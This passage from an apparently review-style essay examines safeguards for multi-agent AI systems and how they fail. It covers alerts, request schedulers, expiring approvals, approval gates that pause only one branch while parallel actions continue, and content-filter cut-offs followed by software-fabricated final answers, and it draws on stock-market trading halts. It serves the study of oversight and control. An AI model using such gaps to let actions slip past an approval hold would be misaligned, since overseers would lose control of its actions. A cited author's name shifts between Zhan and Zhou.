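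These tests ran under favourable conditions, with scripted workers in place of language models and an accurate alert that named the faulty output. A silent failure would produce no such alert. Zhan and colleagues also used real models to control lamps and post announcements for meeting rooms, and no wrong action took effect after the alert. But when they spread 63 agents over 63 sites, the central program that collects the records fell up to 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided further faulty actions. Because the agents shared this program, a delay in it could make the safeguard too slow for all of them at once.

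*OrchestraBench* (2026) also provides evidence that a reliable alert is needed. Its measure of how far a hidden fault spreads rose from 0.9 in three-stage pipelines to 4.6 in seven-stage pipelines. When a language model chose where to send the work, the spread stayed below 1, mostly because the model received a trusted signal about the earlier stages.

Queues and rate limits help when agents share a scarce resource. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) simulated a language model service and agents that shared one connection to it. Under heavy demand, 72 to 100 per cent of uncoordinated agents failed, compared with 0 to 18 per cent when a scheduler managed their requests. With only a limit on simultaneous requests, 9 of 11 agents still failed. Coordinating retries mattered most. Agents that retry independently can send requests at the same time and recreate the overload, as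 in the metastable failures of cloud services. With the full scheduler, two of 11 agents failed in one test and none in another test of the same scenario, so small differences between settings mean little.

Approvals can go out of date during a wait. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often this happens in five simulators of self-adjusting systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. They rechecked correctly approved actions eight simulator steps later and found that between 3.4 and 24.7 per cent were no longer acceptable.

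They then gave each approval an expiry time, estimated roughly as

lifetime in steps = distance from the safety limit ÷ recent change per step

If a network may lose at most 10 per cent of its data packets, now loses 6 per cent, and its loss rate has recently been changing by about 1 percentage point per step, an approval lasts four steps. With this rule, stale approvals fell to between 0 and 1.8 per cent. The rule did not change average performance in the sensor network (−960 with or without it, where higher is better), but rejecting every approval older than a fixed age lowered it to −1,200. The simulators contained no teams of language-model agents, but the results support checking an action again when a hold ends.

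Approval gates do not always stop what their users expect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined six widely used agent frameworks. Five offer approval before an action, and in all five a pause held only its own branch while parallel actions went ahead. Gates that work as intended can still differ in how much they help. *agent-risk* (2026) compares two gates that block a risky step and let the agent try again, and only one met the preset limits for harm and task success. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), checks before actions helped all eight agents on telecoms tasks, but results on airline tasks were mixed. The last two studies put gates on individual agents, so they provide little evidence about interactions between agents.

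An automatic cut-off can also create failures. Wang and colleagues searched a public collection of failed runs for signs of such cut-offs. In 26 of 58 runs by one kind of agent team, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels mostly attribute these failures to other agents.

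### Trading pauses

Exchanges have used trading pauses for years in automated markets with real money at stake. During the flash crash of May 2010, prices steadied after a five-second pause in E-Mini futures trading. The timing suggests that a few seconds of slack gave buyers a chance to return, but one episode can't show what would have happened without the pause.

That pause did not cover individual shares, so American exchanges introduced pauses for those too. From June 2010, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. In 2013 the exchanges began to replace this rule with "limit up-limit down" bands, which keep trades within a set percentage of a share's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading pauses.

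On 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply as the American market opened, and the bands triggered well over a thousand halts, most of them in exchange-traded funds. These funds hold collections of shares and trade like shares themselves. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy the fund when it is cheap and sell the underlying shares. This requires current prices and the ability to trade, but that morning many shares had opened late or were halted. Some funds fell by 20 per cent or more, far below any reasonable estimate of the value of their holdings.

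Suppose a fund is invested equally in 100 shares and trading in 20 of them has stopped. If each of the 20 could reopen up to 10 per cent above or below its last price, the fund's value is uncertain by up to 2 per cent either way. A cautious trader will buy the fund only at a discount, which may trigger a halt in the fund itself. Each halt follows its rule, but together the halts interfere with the pricing that the rules were meant to protect. This resembles a component interaction accident, although heavy selling and late openings also contributed, and prices had to fall before any halt could begin.

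A pause may also change behaviour before it starts. Traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt may sell early, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect, and studies of different markets disagree about whether it occurs. It is hard to measure because a price close to its limit is usually moving fast already. An often-cited example is China in January 2016, when a new rule paused trading for 15 minutes if the main share index fell 5 per cent and ended it for the day if the index fell 7 per cent. The market reached both limits on two of the rule's first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the rule. The magnet effect could explain these falls, but so could bad economic news.

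The lesson about funds applies well to agents that depend on one another's output. If a company holds a stock report but lets the purchasing agent continue, that agent has to use old figures or guess. It is safer to let information through and hold the final purchase. This also keeps the total delay short, as the earlier calculation of hold times showed. The magnet effect applies less readily, because an agent would have to know that a hold was coming and have a reason to act before it. This is more likely among agents buying for rival firms than among agents of one company.

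Exchanges also have an advantage over most agent systems because a price is a single public number that a computer can compare with a limit thousands of times a second. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, messages with missing evidence caused most of the silent failures. No such number revealed those messages, so an automatic halt like the exchanges' would have missed them.
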